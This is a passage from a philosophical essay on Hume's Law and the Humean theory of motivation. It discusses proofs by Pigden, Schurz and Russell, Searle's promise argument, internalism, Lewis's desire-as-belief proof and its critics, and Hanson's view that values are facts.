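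Pigden calls an expression vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if we can replace it in this way without making the argument invalid. He then proves that, in ordinary first-order logic, a predicate that is absent from the premises can occur only vacuously in the conclusion. Giving such a predicate a new meaning doesn't affect whether the premises are true. If some new meaning made the conclusion false while the premises were true, the argument would not have been valid. So the repaired law is that no *non-vacuous* "ought" follows from an "is". Likewise, no non-vacuous conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention them, which is part of his point.

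The proof applies only to words whose meaning can be changed without making a valid argument invalid. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats "it ought to be that" as a logical term with a fixed meaning, like "not". Pigden therefore has to deny that deontic logic is really logic. He argues that its supposed laws are moral doctrines, which some people reject without contradicting themselves.

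Gerhard Schurz kept deontic logic and in 1997 proved a different version. In his version, we can replace everything inside the "ought" and the argument stays valid. Argument A is just as valid with "every New Zealander ought *not* to be shot", so anyone who derives an "ought" this way could have derived the opposite one from the same facts. His proof covers a very wide range of deontic logics, as long as they contain no bridge principle, an axiom that connects what is the case with what ought to be.

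### Changing only the ideals

The logician Gillian Russell sorts sentences by what could make them false rather than by their words. Her proof in *How to Prove Hume's Law* uses a standard kind of model from deontic logic. Each model has a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. One of them is the actual world, and at least one is ideal. "It ought to be that A" is true if A holds in every ideal world, and "it is permissible that A" is true if A holds in at least one.

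Suppose a model has only two worlds. In the actual world, the government builds a dam and the fish die out. In the other, it doesn't and they survive. If only the second world is ideal, "the fish ought to survive" is true. If only the first is ideal and nothing else changes, "the fish ought to survive" is false, but "the fish die out" is still true.

Gillian Russell uses this test to define normative and descriptive sentences. A sentence is **normative** if, in at least one model, it is true but could be made false by changing only the ideal worlds. Otherwise it is **descriptive**. The same test applies to a set of premises, which counts as true when all its members are. On this definition, a sentence can contain "ought" and still be descriptive. "Either the government ought to build the dam or it is not the case that it ought to" is true in every model, so changing the ideal worlds cannot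 make it false.

Her version of Hume's Law is then a theorem:

Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion would be true no matter which worlds were ideal.

To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and some choice of ideal worlds would make the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they stay true under that choice. The resulting model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

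The theorem deals with both of Prior's arguments. His "or" sentence is normative, because in a model where the English don't drink tea, its truth depends on which worlds are ideal. Argument B therefore has a normative premise, so it isn't a counterexample. Argument A falls under the exception, because if tea-drinking is common, the "or" sentence is true whichever worlds are ideal.

As Humberstone reports, a reader for Gillian Russell's publisher noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the conclusion is normative. The theorem is clearer without it. Facts can entail an "ought" only if they make it true no matter which worlds are ideal. So an "ought" that follows from the engineers' forecasts cannot help them choose between her ideals and his.

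### "Ought" implies "can"

Prior's examples are contrived, but the exception also has to cover an argument that people actually use. Many philosophers accept that if somebody ought to do something, she can do it. In 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that it follows that if she cannot do it, it is not the case that she ought to. On this view, "the government cannot empty the valley by noon" entails "it is not the case that the government ought to empty the valley by noon", so a conclusion about what somebody ought to do follows from a premise about what is possible.

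We might reply that the conclusion only denies an obligation and so isn't really a value judgement. Gillian Russell answers that similar principles contain no "not", such as that whatever is necessary is permissible. Her theorem applies to all of these principles in the same way. If there is no possible world in which the valley is empty by noon, no choice of ideal worlds can include one, so changing the ideals can't make it true that the valley ought to be empty by noon.

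Which obligations "ought implies can" rules out depends on what "can" means. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) separates several readings of the principle. The weakest is only that nobody has contradictory obligations, and a much stronger one is that people ought to bring about only what they are able to. An eclipse of the moon is possible, but nobody is able to cause one, so it would be odd to tell someone that she ought to. Gillian Russell's formal version of the principle concerns possibility rather than ability.

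Pigden denies that "ought implies can" is a law of logic. Luther held that God necessarily foreknows everything, which seems to make every human act necessary, yet he also held that God forbids some of those acts. That may be bad theology, but Pigden does not think logic alone can refute it. If Pigden is right, the principle is a moral one, Mavrodes's argument has an unstated moral premise, and the argument does not require an exception to Hume's Law.

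Which of them is right matters little for step 2. Schurz showed that when "ought implies can" lets us derive a prescription to act from facts alone, the same facts also imply that the action gets done. We can use the principle to show that the government doesn't have a supposed duty, but not to show that it ought to do anything it wasn't already going to do.

### How much falls under the exception

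The exception was partly a response to criticism. Greg Restall and Gillian Russell had published a proof without it in 2010. They counted a sentence as normative only if *every* model in which it is true could be changed to make it false. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that "every citizen ought to vote" then fails to count as normative, because it is automatically true in a model with no citizens and no change of ideals can make it false there. The 2010 law therefore did not apply to a sentence that anybody would call moral. Vranas also showed that the law failed in a language that could express necessity, because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory" in models of this kind.

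The newer definition requires only one model in which the sentence could become false, so it includes "every citizen ought to vote". But "nobody is a citizen" entails that sentence, so the theorem now needs the exception to allow this argument too.

Humberstone thinks the exception may be too broad. He uses the same general theorem to prove a barrier that nobody believes in, between universal premises and conclusions like "something is F". Universal sentences stay true when we remove things from a model, but "something is F" may not, so the theorem implies that universal premises don't entail such conclusions, apart from exceptions. Yet "everything is F" does entail "something is F", given the usual assumption that at least one thing exists. The theorem still holds because this obvious counterexample counts as an exception. Humberstone objects that a clause meant for debatable cases has become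 a "gaping hole".

This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a full explanation of why Hume's Law seems so obvious. A result of this form is not by itself evidence of an interesting gap, so we have to look at which conclusions the exception allows. For "ought", it allows only conclusions that would be true under any ideals. Such conclusions don't help someone decide about a dam, so the objection weakens Hume's Law less than it weakens the general theorem behind it.

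### Searle's promise

Nobody would act on Prior's arguments, but the American philosopher John Searle claimed in 1964 to have derived an "ought" that people would act on. His example was a promise to pay five dollars:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has undertaken an obligation to pay him.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay him.
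5. So Jones ought to pay him.

Searle filled the gaps with further premises that he took to be factual, for example that Jones was speaking seriously and that Smith has not released him. He also limited the conclusion to what Jones ought to do, other things being equal. He thought the argument needed no moral principle, because to promise is to undertake an obligation.

The main reply, from R. M. Hare and others, is that "promised" can be taken in two ways. An anthropologist could report that Jones did what his society calls promising, and that his neighbours will hold him to it, without thinking that he owes Smith anything. If line 2 means only this, it follows from line 1, but it shows only that Jones's society *regards* him as obliged. If line 2 means that Jones really has bound himself, it follows from line 1 only given the principle that people who say such words in such circumstances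 ought to do what they said. Searle could insist that the second meaning is the ordinary one, but then someone who rejects the practice of promising can decline to say that Jones promised, much as an atheist can agree about everything that has happened at a shrine and decline to call it holy.

Suppose, however, that Searle is right about what "promise" means. Pigden's 1989 paper offers a second defence, which treats the definition as an unstated premise. Once we add "to promise is to put oneself under an obligation", the premises contain a moral word, so the argument doesn't violate the strict logical version of Hume's Law. That version is also close to trivial, as Pigden admits. If facts and a dictionary were enough to produce a genuine "ought", a defender of step 2 would have lost what he cared about. Pigden thinks that no such definition of a moral word in non-moral terms is correct, but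 he bases this further claim on G. E. Moore's "open question" argument, not on Hume's Law.

The theorems about models cannot refute Searle either. On his view, Jones cannot make the promise in the right circumstances without having an obligation. Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, show that if we build this view into one of the theorems, we can't hold Jones's words fixed while we vary the ideals freely, so the test classifies the report of what he said as an *ethical* claim. The theorem still holds, but only because a description of someone's speech now counts as a value judgement. The same difficulty arises for anyone who thinks that being at least somewhat bad is part of the concept of pain.

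Woods and Maguire criticised a proof by Daniel Singer and the one that Restall and Russell published in 2010. Gillian Russell's later definition also holds the facts fixed while it varies the ideals, so it seems open to the same complaint. Her theorem shows what follows if facts and ideals can vary independently, but Searle disputes that they can. The two meanings of "promised" are a fairly convincing answer to him, although that answer comes from thinking about promises, not from the theorem.

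### General claims and future claims

Gillian Russell's proof is interesting largely because it works for subjects that have nothing to do with ethics. It needs only a way to change a model that keeps the premises true and can make the conclusion false. *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden, 2025), a review of Russell's book of the same name, gives the example of a model that contains only two of the Cambridge spies, Burgess and Maclean, both of whom fled to Russia. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true in that model. Adding Anthony Blunt, who stayed in Britain, makes it false, while "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" remains true.

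| Barrier | What we change in the model | Example that stays true | Example that can become false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular to universal | Add individuals | Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia | All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia |
| Past to future | Exchange one possible future for another | The river flooded last year | The river will flood next year |
| Descriptive to normative | Change which worlds are ideal | The fish die out | The fish ought to survive |

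Prior's trick works against all of these barriers. For example, "the river flooded last year" entails "the river flooded last year, or it will flood next year", and we can ask whether the second sentence is about the future, just as we asked whether Prior's sentence was about ethics.

Pigden argues that Hume's Law gives "no support whatsoever" to the view that value claims lack a truth-value, which is his most important point for the four-step argument. We can't derive an "ought" from an "is" for essentially the same reason that the first two barriers hold, and nobody concludes from those barriers that universal claims or claims about the future are neither true nor false. The law is also consistent with the common view that the non-moral facts fix the moral ones. If they do, Pigden says, the connection is not a truth of logic.

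In an earlier paper, Pigden blames the verification theory of meaning for the fact that so many philosophers have thought Hume's Law showed something special about values. Verificationists thought that ordinary factual claims, including claims about hedgehogs, followed more or less directly from claims about possible experience. That left ethics as the only subject with a logical gap between its claims and the evidence for them, and it was natural to explain this by saying that moral sentences don't state anything. Philippa Foot believed that they do, but she accepted enough of the theory that she had to deny the gap. If we drop the theory, there are gaps in nearly every subject, and the one in ethics needs no special explanation.

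Schurz attaches more significance to the law. His proof depends on how "ought" behaves in deontic logic, and Pigden concedes that if the gap existed because of something peculiar to "ought", non-cognitivism might be the best explanation. But it is hard to believe that anything peculiar to "ought" is responsible when there is a proof that also covers claims about spies and floods.

### What step 2 still needs

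Hume's Law rules out only entailment, while step 2 needs the stronger claim that facts give value judgements no support at all. That claim doesn't follow merely because a moral conclusion always depends on some earlier moral assumption. The engineers' credences about the leak also depended on priors that no observation had supplied. *Facts, Values and Quanta* discusses Hume's Law alongside his doubts about induction, under the heading "No 'probable' from an 'is'".

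A better candidate for the difference is that later events can show a factual assumption to be wrong. An engineer who assumes that floods will continue at their past rate may find that they become more frequent. Schurz argues that we cannot test an "ought" by deriving predictions from it and seeing whether they come true. In his view, as Pigden quotes him, it is not "the function of ethical norms and values to explain or predict" what people do, but to guide it. If that is correct, it is roughly the extra premise that step 2 needs. But it is a substantial claim about what value judgements are for, and no theorem about entailment proves it.

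Hume himself would have accepted that facts can support value judgements. Pigden points out that Hume defined a virtue as any quality of mind that gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and said we can find out which qualities have this effect by examining "a plain matter of fact". Hume concluded that they are the qualities useful or agreeable to their possessor or to other people. Pigden doubts the definition, and doubts that human beings are disposed to approve of the same things. But if Hume was right about both, careful observation of what people approve of would be evidence about what is virtuous, even though no "ought" follows from an "is" by logic alone.

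## Whether a value judgement is a belief or a desire

Hume had another argument about reason and morality, which doesn't depend on what entails what and bears more directly on step 3. It appears a few pages before the paragraph on "is" and "ought", in the section of the *Treatise* titled *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. Hume observed that morality affects what people do. They often act from duty, and they often refrain from doing something because they think it would be unjust. But he held that reason alone never has such effects. He concluded that the rules of morality "are not conclusions of our reason".

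Earlier, in Book 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume had defended the premise that reason alone cannot move us to act. He argued that a merchant uses arithmetic to add up an account only because he wants to pay a debt or go to market. Similarly, reasoning about causes moves us only if we already care about the cause or its effect. So reasoning directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else, which is what Hume meant when he called reason "the slave of the passions".

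He also argued that a passion can't be true or false because it isn't a copy of anything, whereas a belief is a copy and is false if it doesn't match the original. Hume even said that when he is angry, he no more refers to any other object than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. This seems wrong about anger, since the engineer who opposes the dam may well be angry at the ministry about the valley. But Hume needs only the weaker point that a mental state can be about something without representing it as true. For example, the engineer can want the fish to survive without believing that they will.

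Modern philosophers usually discuss the argument as a puzzle, which Michael Smith set out in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, explains, there could be no moral judgements at all if these three claims were all true:

1. Moral judgements are beliefs (cognitivism).
2. Moral judgements have motivational force of their own (internalism).
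3. No belief has motivational force of its own (the Humean theory of motivation).

A non-cognitivist accepts the last two and rejects cognitivism. This is probably the best-known argument for step 3 that doesn't depend on the verification theory of meaning.

Hume's own conclusion may have been weaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* points out that he denied only that moral evaluation comes from reason *alone*. A feeling can cause a belief that is still true or false, as when nausea makes someone think that the fish was off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports heated debate about what he intended. Whatever he intended, anyone who uses his argument for step 3 has to add that a moral judgement *is* a passion or desire, not just the product of one.

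### The shopper and the detective

Most Humeans now explain the difference between beliefs and desires with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might contain the same words. But if both include butter and the man bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a difference in "direction of fit". Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

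Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of what the two states do. Roughly, someone who believes that *p* tends to stop believing it when she has a perception that *p* is false. Someone who desires that *p* tends to go on desiring it after such a perception, and is disposed to bring *p* about. If the engineer believes that everyone has left the valley and then sees smoke coming from a chimney, he stops believing it. But if he wants the valley to stay inhabited and sees a row of empty houses, he still wants it, and he may write to the ministry.

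Sobel and Copp argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) that this account is either circular or false. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles but still believes that the road is dry, because she doesn't trust the appearance. Requiring that she take the perception to be accurate would make the account circular, since taking it to be accurate is itself a belief. They also describe a football fan, Sue, who wants the 49ers to win but loses interest whenever they start losing. Her desire disappears when the facts go against it, as only a belief is supposed to do. They think it doesn't help to say that beliefs *ought* to fit the world, while the world ought to fit our desires, because that presupposes the difference to be explained, that a belief can be true while a desire can only be satisfied.

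Two things can differ even if nobody can define the difference without circularity, so I don't think these objections show that beliefs and desires are the same. But they do weaken the case for using direction of fit to classify moral judgements.

Another of Sobel and Copp's characters, Jim, is so certain that 2 + 2 = 4 that no appearance to the contrary would change his mind, yet he plainly has a belief. So even if nothing the engineer could observe would change his judgement about the fish, that doesn't make the judgement a desire.

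The desire that the fish survive and the judgement that their survival would be good have different contents. If the fish die out, that doesn't count against the judgement, because it wasn't a prediction that they would survive. A single state could therefore be like the detective's list with regard to whether survival is good, and like the shopper's list with regard to survival itself. Humeans usually answer that the belief and the desire can always be separated, since a person can go on believing that something is good after she has stopped caring about it. That is plausible, but if people can sincerely judge that something is good and not care about it, that counts against internalism, which the argument against cognitivism needs.

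### What reasoning can correct in a desire

For Hume, a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief about what exists or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. For example, someone might long for a piece of fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stop longing for it once he is convinced that it isn't. Even then, Hume thought, it is strictly the judgement that is unreasonable and not the passion. If there is no such mistake, we cannot use reason to justify or condemn the passion. In his view, a person makes no error of reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, if he accepts ruin to save a stranger from a moment's discomfort, or if he knowingly prefers the lesser of two goods for himself.

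Incoherence is missing from Hume's list, but most of his modern followers would add it. Decision theorists describe an agent by her credences, C, and by a function V that measures how desirable she finds each proposition. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out the rule that connects them. If A can come true in several mutually exclusive ways, then

> V(A) = the sum, over each way A₁, A₂, …, of V(Aᵢ) × C(Aᵢ | A)

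Suppose an engineer values building embankments at 10 if the farmers are compensated and at 2 if they are not, and thinks the two outcomes are equally likely if the embankments go ahead. She should then value building them at 6, the average. If she values it at 12, she has made a mistake, even if all her factual beliefs are true and she has not chosen bad means to any end. Hájek and Pettit note that a Humean can accept this. The averaging rule doesn't determine which number she should change, and a person who would rather destroy the world than scratch his finger can satisfy it.

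Sinhababu states the Humean theory as two theses. The first is that action requires a desire, and no other mental state except a belief about means. The second is that reasoning can change a desire as its conclusion only if there is a desire among its premises. Without the second thesis, someone could reason from beliefs alone to a new desire and then act on it, so reason would not be subordinate to desire, even though every action would still require one. The four-step argument therefore depends much more on the second thesis than on the first.

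Sinhababu defends both only as truths about human beings, and thinks that creatures with a different psychology are possible. Truths about human beings are enough to raise a puzzle about human moral judgements, but not to support a general claim about what intelligence can do to values. Bostrom did not rest his thesis on Hume's theory.

Desires also change without any reasoning. Sinhababu borrows an example from Hume, in which Themistocles secretly plans to burn the ships of the other Greek states and make Athens supreme at sea. He tells only Aristides, who reports to the Athenians that the plan is very advantageous and very unjust, and they reject it unanimously. One historian took this as proof of their love of justice, but Hume thought "advantage" was too abstract to excite them, and that they might have voted differently if they had pictured the burning ships. If he was right, a more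 vivid description could have changed what they wanted without correcting any mistake. The same could be true of the engineer who changes her mind about the dam after meeting the families. Whether she learned something or was only moved depends on whether there was a fact for her to learn.

### Beliefs that move people, and judgements that don't

One way to resist the argument is to claim that beliefs can motivate action on their own. In *Desire as belief* (1988), the American philosopher David Lewis describes a department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and cooperative. Meane is the opposite, but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have moved you to act against your desires.

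Lewis, a Humean, replied that some desires are warm and some are cold. Wanting Neiss as a colleague is warm, because you enjoy the prospect. Wanting to hire the best candidate is cold, but it is still a desire, and cold desires can move us too.

This reply risks making "desire" mean whatever moves people, which would make the Humean theory trivially true. Sinhababu tries to avoid this by giving desires other effects that we can look for. They direct attention, and they produce pleasure or displeasure when their objects become more or less likely. Some desires are aversions, which typically produce anxiety and relief rather than delight and disappointment. This fits much dutiful behaviour. Someone who keeps a tiresome promise may get no delight from it, but would feel uneasy about breaking it and relieved when it was over. An anti-Humean can answer that the moral belief produced the aversion,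 and then the dispute is about which came first. May (2012), in *Moral psychology, empirical work in*, makes this point about brain research. Such research might show that normal action always needs a desire, but many anti-Humeans already accept that. The question is whether the desire always has to come before the moral belief.

Other philosophers reject internalism. Their main example is the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes him as apparently rational and strong-willed, and as seeming to make moral judgements while remaining "utterly indifferent". Internalists often reply that he isn't really making moral judgements, and that by "wrong" he means only "what other people call wrong". This may be right about some psychopaths, but it is much less convincing about people with depression, which Bromwich (2013) mentions as an everyday case. A woman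 who has spent years working for refugees may become so depressed that she can't bring herself to care about them. It would be strange to tell her that she no longer knows what "ought" means, particularly if she is miserable partly because she thinks she ought to be helping.

Many internalists have therefore weakened their claim. According to *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, they now say that a person who judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it *if* she meets some further condition, such as not suffering from depression or exhaustion. This claim is consistent with the refugee worker's case, but it no longer supports the non-cognitivist's argument. Perhaps meeting the condition includes having a standing desire to do what one ought. A person's moral judgement could then be an ordinary belief, which motivates her when she is well because she also has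 that desire, as the Humean theory requires.

So the version of internalism that would rule out cognitivism seems to be false, and the remaining version is compatible with cognitivism. Hume himself wrote that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". He was attacking philosophers who thought that moral truths must move every rational being, but externalists draw the same distinction.

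### Lewis's proof

Lewis thought that mathematics could settle part of the dispute. If believing that something is good really does guarantee a desire for it, then the strength of the desire should depend on how confident the person is. The simplest version of this idea, which Lewis called "desire as belief", is that for every proposition A and every rational agent,

> V(A) = C(A is good)

Here Lewis treats goodness as all or nothing and measures desirability on a scale from 0 to 1. His proof also assumes that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, calls this assumption Invariance.

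The reason for Invariance lies in how decision theorists calculate V. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the steps. Let *w* be a complete possible world, and let u(*w*) be the value that the agent gives it. Then

> V(A) = the sum, over all worlds *w*, of C(*w* | A) × u(*w*)

The weights are already credences given A, so conditionalising on A doesn't change them. Lewis also thought that learning A couldn't change the values of the worlds, because a complete description of a world includes what is good there. His example was a world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer horribly for ever. He valued that world highly, by its own standard of what is good, but gave it almost no credence.

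The proof itself is short:

1. Before the agent learns A, V(A) = C(A is good), by desire as belief.
2. After she learns A, her desire for A equals C(A is good | A), by desire as belief and conditionalising.
3. Her desire for A is the same before and after, by Invariance.
4. So C(A is good | A) = C(A is good).

The last line means that A and "A is good" are probabilistically independent, so learning one doesn't affect the engineer's credence in the other. A rational agent could start with credences like these, but ordinary learning soon makes the two propositions dependent. Let A be "the government builds the dam", and let "A is good" mean that it would be good for the government to build it, whether or not it does. Suppose the engineer then learns from an infallible cynic that A and "A is good" are not both true.

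| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 0.3 | 0 |
| Built, and not good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| Not built, and good | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| Not built, and not good | 0.2 | 2/7 |

Before she talks to the cynic, her credence that building the dam would be good is 0.6. Her credence that it would be good given that the government builds it is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, which is also 0.6, so the two propositions are independent. Afterwards, her credence that it would be good is about 0.43, but her credence that it would be good given that the government builds it is 0. By desire as belief, she now desires the dam to degree 0.43. If she then hears that construction has begun, her desire must fall to 0, which Invariance rules out.

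The problem doesn't depend on her having learned something so odd. If she had learned that at least one of the two propositions is true, her credence that the dam would be good would have risen to 0.75, while her credence that it would be good given that the government builds it would have stayed at 0.6. Saying that desires only roughly match beliefs about the good doesn't help much either, because the gaps can be very large, as Hájek and Pettit point out. Except in trivial cases, then, nobody can satisfy both assumptions and go on conditionalising. Lewis rejected desire as belief because he was not willing to give up conditionalising.

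There are good reasons to doubt that this proves step 3. The philosopher Graham Oddie thought that the proof, if sound, would come as close to refuting realism about value as any argument could, but Hájek and Pettit, who quote him, disagree. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that we can read "A is good" as "A would satisfy my considered desires". The mathematics is the same, so a subjectivist who thinks that rational people want what they expect to satisfy them faces the same difficulty. Williams adds that expressivists may face it too, because if believing that something is good is just valuing it, they also seem to need the equation that Lewis refuted.

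The equation also has little to do with what causes action. Bradley and Stefánsson read it as a requirement of rationality, and Smith, a Humean, explicitly allows that rationality might require certain desires to go with certain beliefs.

### Ways out of the proof

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. On a common interpretation, V(A) measures how welcome the news that A is true would be, and A is no longer news once we have learned it. Someone who is nearly certain of surviving the day won't be very pleased to learn that she will, though she would be horrified to learn that she won't. Suppose that surviving is 20 points better than dying and that "no news" counts as 0. If her chance of surviving is 0.5, the news that she will survive has a value of 10 and the news that she won't has a value of −10. If her chance is 0.99, the values are 0.2 and −19.8. Once she has learned that she will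 survive, the value of that news is 0.

A realist may object that how good it would be for the fish to survive doesn't depend on how likely they are to survive. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numerical values change. The ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay the same, and they think this ranking is what an objectivist should care about. The reply seems right, but it also means that whether Invariance is true depends on what we want V to measure, and that is a rather weak basis for refuting anything in ethics.

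They also have a simpler objection to desire as belief. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. We are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the equation our desire to save her is close to 1. Saving both would be about twice as desirable, but a credence cannot exceed 1. The equation fails to distinguish being very sure that something is good from thinking that it is very good. So even if Lewis's proof fails, he was right to reject the thesis.

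Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a replacement that avoids this confusion. A rational person, he says, desires something to the degree that she expects good from it:

> V(A) = the sum, over each degree of goodness *g*, of *g* × C(the world is good to degree *g* | A)

If the engineer thinks that with the dam there is a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.4 chance of one worth 0, she should desire the dam to degree 6. These credences are conditional on the dam, so learning that the government will build it doesn't change them, and she never has to treat the dam and its goodness as independent. Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this. They disagree only about what makes a world good, and Humeans think this depends on people's desires.

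Lewis knew of a closely related view, on which V(A) is the credence that something objectively good happens, given A. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, notes that Lewis did not try to refute it and called it a "comparatively simple and unproblematic" form of anti-Humeanism. The omission matters because, on this view, all rational agents want the same objective good, and their desires differ only because their credences do. Better information would then correct desires in the way that step 4 rules out. Lewis presumably thought that the view had no real chance of being true, but his proof does not support that.

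Williams observes that Broome's proposal deals only with beliefs about the goodness of complete outcomes. We might have hoped it would also explain how the belief that giving to charity is good can move somebody to give. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015) proves that only trivial cases satisfy the proposal together with three other reasonable conditions, so a defender would have to give up one of those conditions.

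Hájek and Pettit stay closer to the original equation by letting the meaning of "good" depend on the speaker's state of mind, as the meaning of "here" depends on where she is. Lewis's proof holds the proposition "A is good" fixed while the agent's credences change. But if "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", the proposition it expresses may change with her credences, and the proof no longer works. Lewis thought this was too easy. For nearly any desire, we can find *some* proposition in which the agent has a matching credence, but this match gives us no reason to say that the proposition is about what is good.

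A more familiar problem, which simple subjectivism also has, is that the two engineers would not be contradicting each other when they disagree. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people assume their minds work in much the same way, so they take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong somewhere. This may explain why the engineers keep arguing, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks one of them is wrong about the dam.

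Their suggestion works better for "right" than for "good". Many consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best expected results *by the agent's own credences*. Which act is right then varies with her credences, even if what is good is the same for everybody. So a person can escape the proof this way without giving up objective value.

Campbell argues that Lewis begged the question. Desire as belief, together with the averaging rule for V, implies that C(A is good) always equals the credence that the outcome is good given A. If so, nobody may divide her credences as in the table above, treating the dam and its goodness as separate matters. But Lewis had argued in the 1970s that, outside trivial cases, no proposition's credence can always equal a given conditional credence. Campbell accepts that Lewis could use that result against desire as belief, but replies that the result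 is controversial and that using it would be a different argument anyway.

Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek had earlier suggested another way around the proof in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997). They proposed measuring desire by what an act would cause rather than by what it would be evidence for. Williams shows that versions of the proof still work on several standard ways of doing this. He is more hopeful about questioning whether an agent can learn a plain fact such as A without changing any of her views about what is good.

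### Whether observation can change beliefs about value

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, take up that last question. They describe each possible world as a pair, made up of a non-evaluative state, which might contain all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which contains all the facts about what is good or what ought to be. They then require the agent's prior to be a product:

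> C(world) = C(its non-evaluative state) × C(its evaluative state)

Some philosophers will object that the physical facts fix the evaluative ones, so we can't combine the two freely. Bradley and List reply that even if this is true, we don't know which moral theory is correct, so a rational agent may have to take seriously several evaluative states for the same physical facts.

Now let *p* be purely non-evaluative and *q* purely evaluative. Then

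> C(*q* | *p*) = C(*p*) × C(*q*) ÷ C(*p*) = C(*q*)

Lewis's proof requires this independence, which holds as long as the agent learns only non-evaluative things. The engineer's first column of credences was a product of 0.5 and 0.6, but the cynic's remark, which was partly about value, removed the independence. If we exclude such remarks, and apply desire as belief only where A is purely non-evaluative and "A is good" is purely evaluative, then desire as belief and Invariance are consistent.

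The drawback is that no purely non-evaluative observation can change a purely evaluative belief. Suppose the engineer has a credence of 0.6 that the extinction of a species is worse than going without the electricity. She can measure the river, interview the families and read every psychological study of what people care about, and her credence will still be 0.6.

She can still learn a lot about the dam. Suppose she thinks it would be bad only if extinction is worse than losing the electricity *and* the fish live nowhere else, and her credence in the second claim is 0.5. Her credence that the dam would be bad is then 0.3, and it rises to 0.6 if a survey confirms that the fish live only in this river. "The dam would be bad" is a mixed claim, and evidence bears on its factual part. The only evaluative beliefs that evidence doesn't bear on are her most basic ones, which are the ones Russell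 and Weber had in mind.

With a different prior, she could reach even these. Let *E* be the claim that most people who live in the valley for a year come to think that extinction is worse, and let *W* be the claim that it *is* worse. *E* is about what people think, so she could establish it by asking them.

| | Product prior | Correlated prior |
|---|---|---|
| *E* and *W* | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| *E* and not *W* | 0.2 | 0.1 |
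| Not *E*, and *W* | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Not *E*, and not *W* | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Credence in *W* before learning *E* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Credence in *W* after learning *E* | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An engineer with the correlated prior thinks that people who know the valley well are more likely to believe that extinction is worse if it really is worse. Even if she is wrong about that, she must become more confident of *W* when she conditionalises on *E*, by the same rule that made her more confident of the leak.

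Bradley and List agree with Lewis that three claims can't all be true: that desire always follows belief about what is good, that learning A never changes the desire for A, and that A is sometimes correlated with its goodness. Humeans reject the first, and someone with a product prior rejects the third. Someone who keeps both must reject the second, but Bradley and List think this is no loss. If the engineer believes that governments mostly build dams that are worth building, then hearing that this one will be built is a reason to think better of it, and it would be odd if she didn't want it a little more.

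Lewis's proof therefore can't establish that observation has no bearing on values. That claim implies that everyone's prior should be a product, which decision theory doesn't require. A non-cognitivist could object that *W* is neither true nor false, so nobody should have a credence in it. But then he is assuming step 3, not arguing for it. A realist who has the product prior can hold that there is a truth about extinction but that no observation will ever help her find it.

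Product priors have the same effect on ordinary facts. For example, a prior can coherently treat each raven's colour as independent of all the others. Under that prior, seeing a hundred black ravens gives us no evidence about the colour of the next one, even though the next raven does have a colour.

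## Whether an agent's values can be inferred from its behaviour

Lewis's proof took the numbers representing the agent's credences and desires as given. If those numbers describe her, then what she values is a fact about her, and we might hope to discover it by observing her behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Values Are Facts* that there is no other kind of value to discover.

Hanson counts as facts not only where every particle is but also abstractions that we fit to the particles, such as temperature. He thinks a creature's utilities are another abstraction of this sort. We look for the utilities and beliefs that best fit what the creature does, even if the fit is only approximate. This gives him three kinds of value:

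- values fitted to someone's actions, including what she will do and what she would do in other circumstances
- values fitted to her attitudes towards actions, such as approval or wariness
- values fitted to a community's social norms, meaning what its members encourage and discourage

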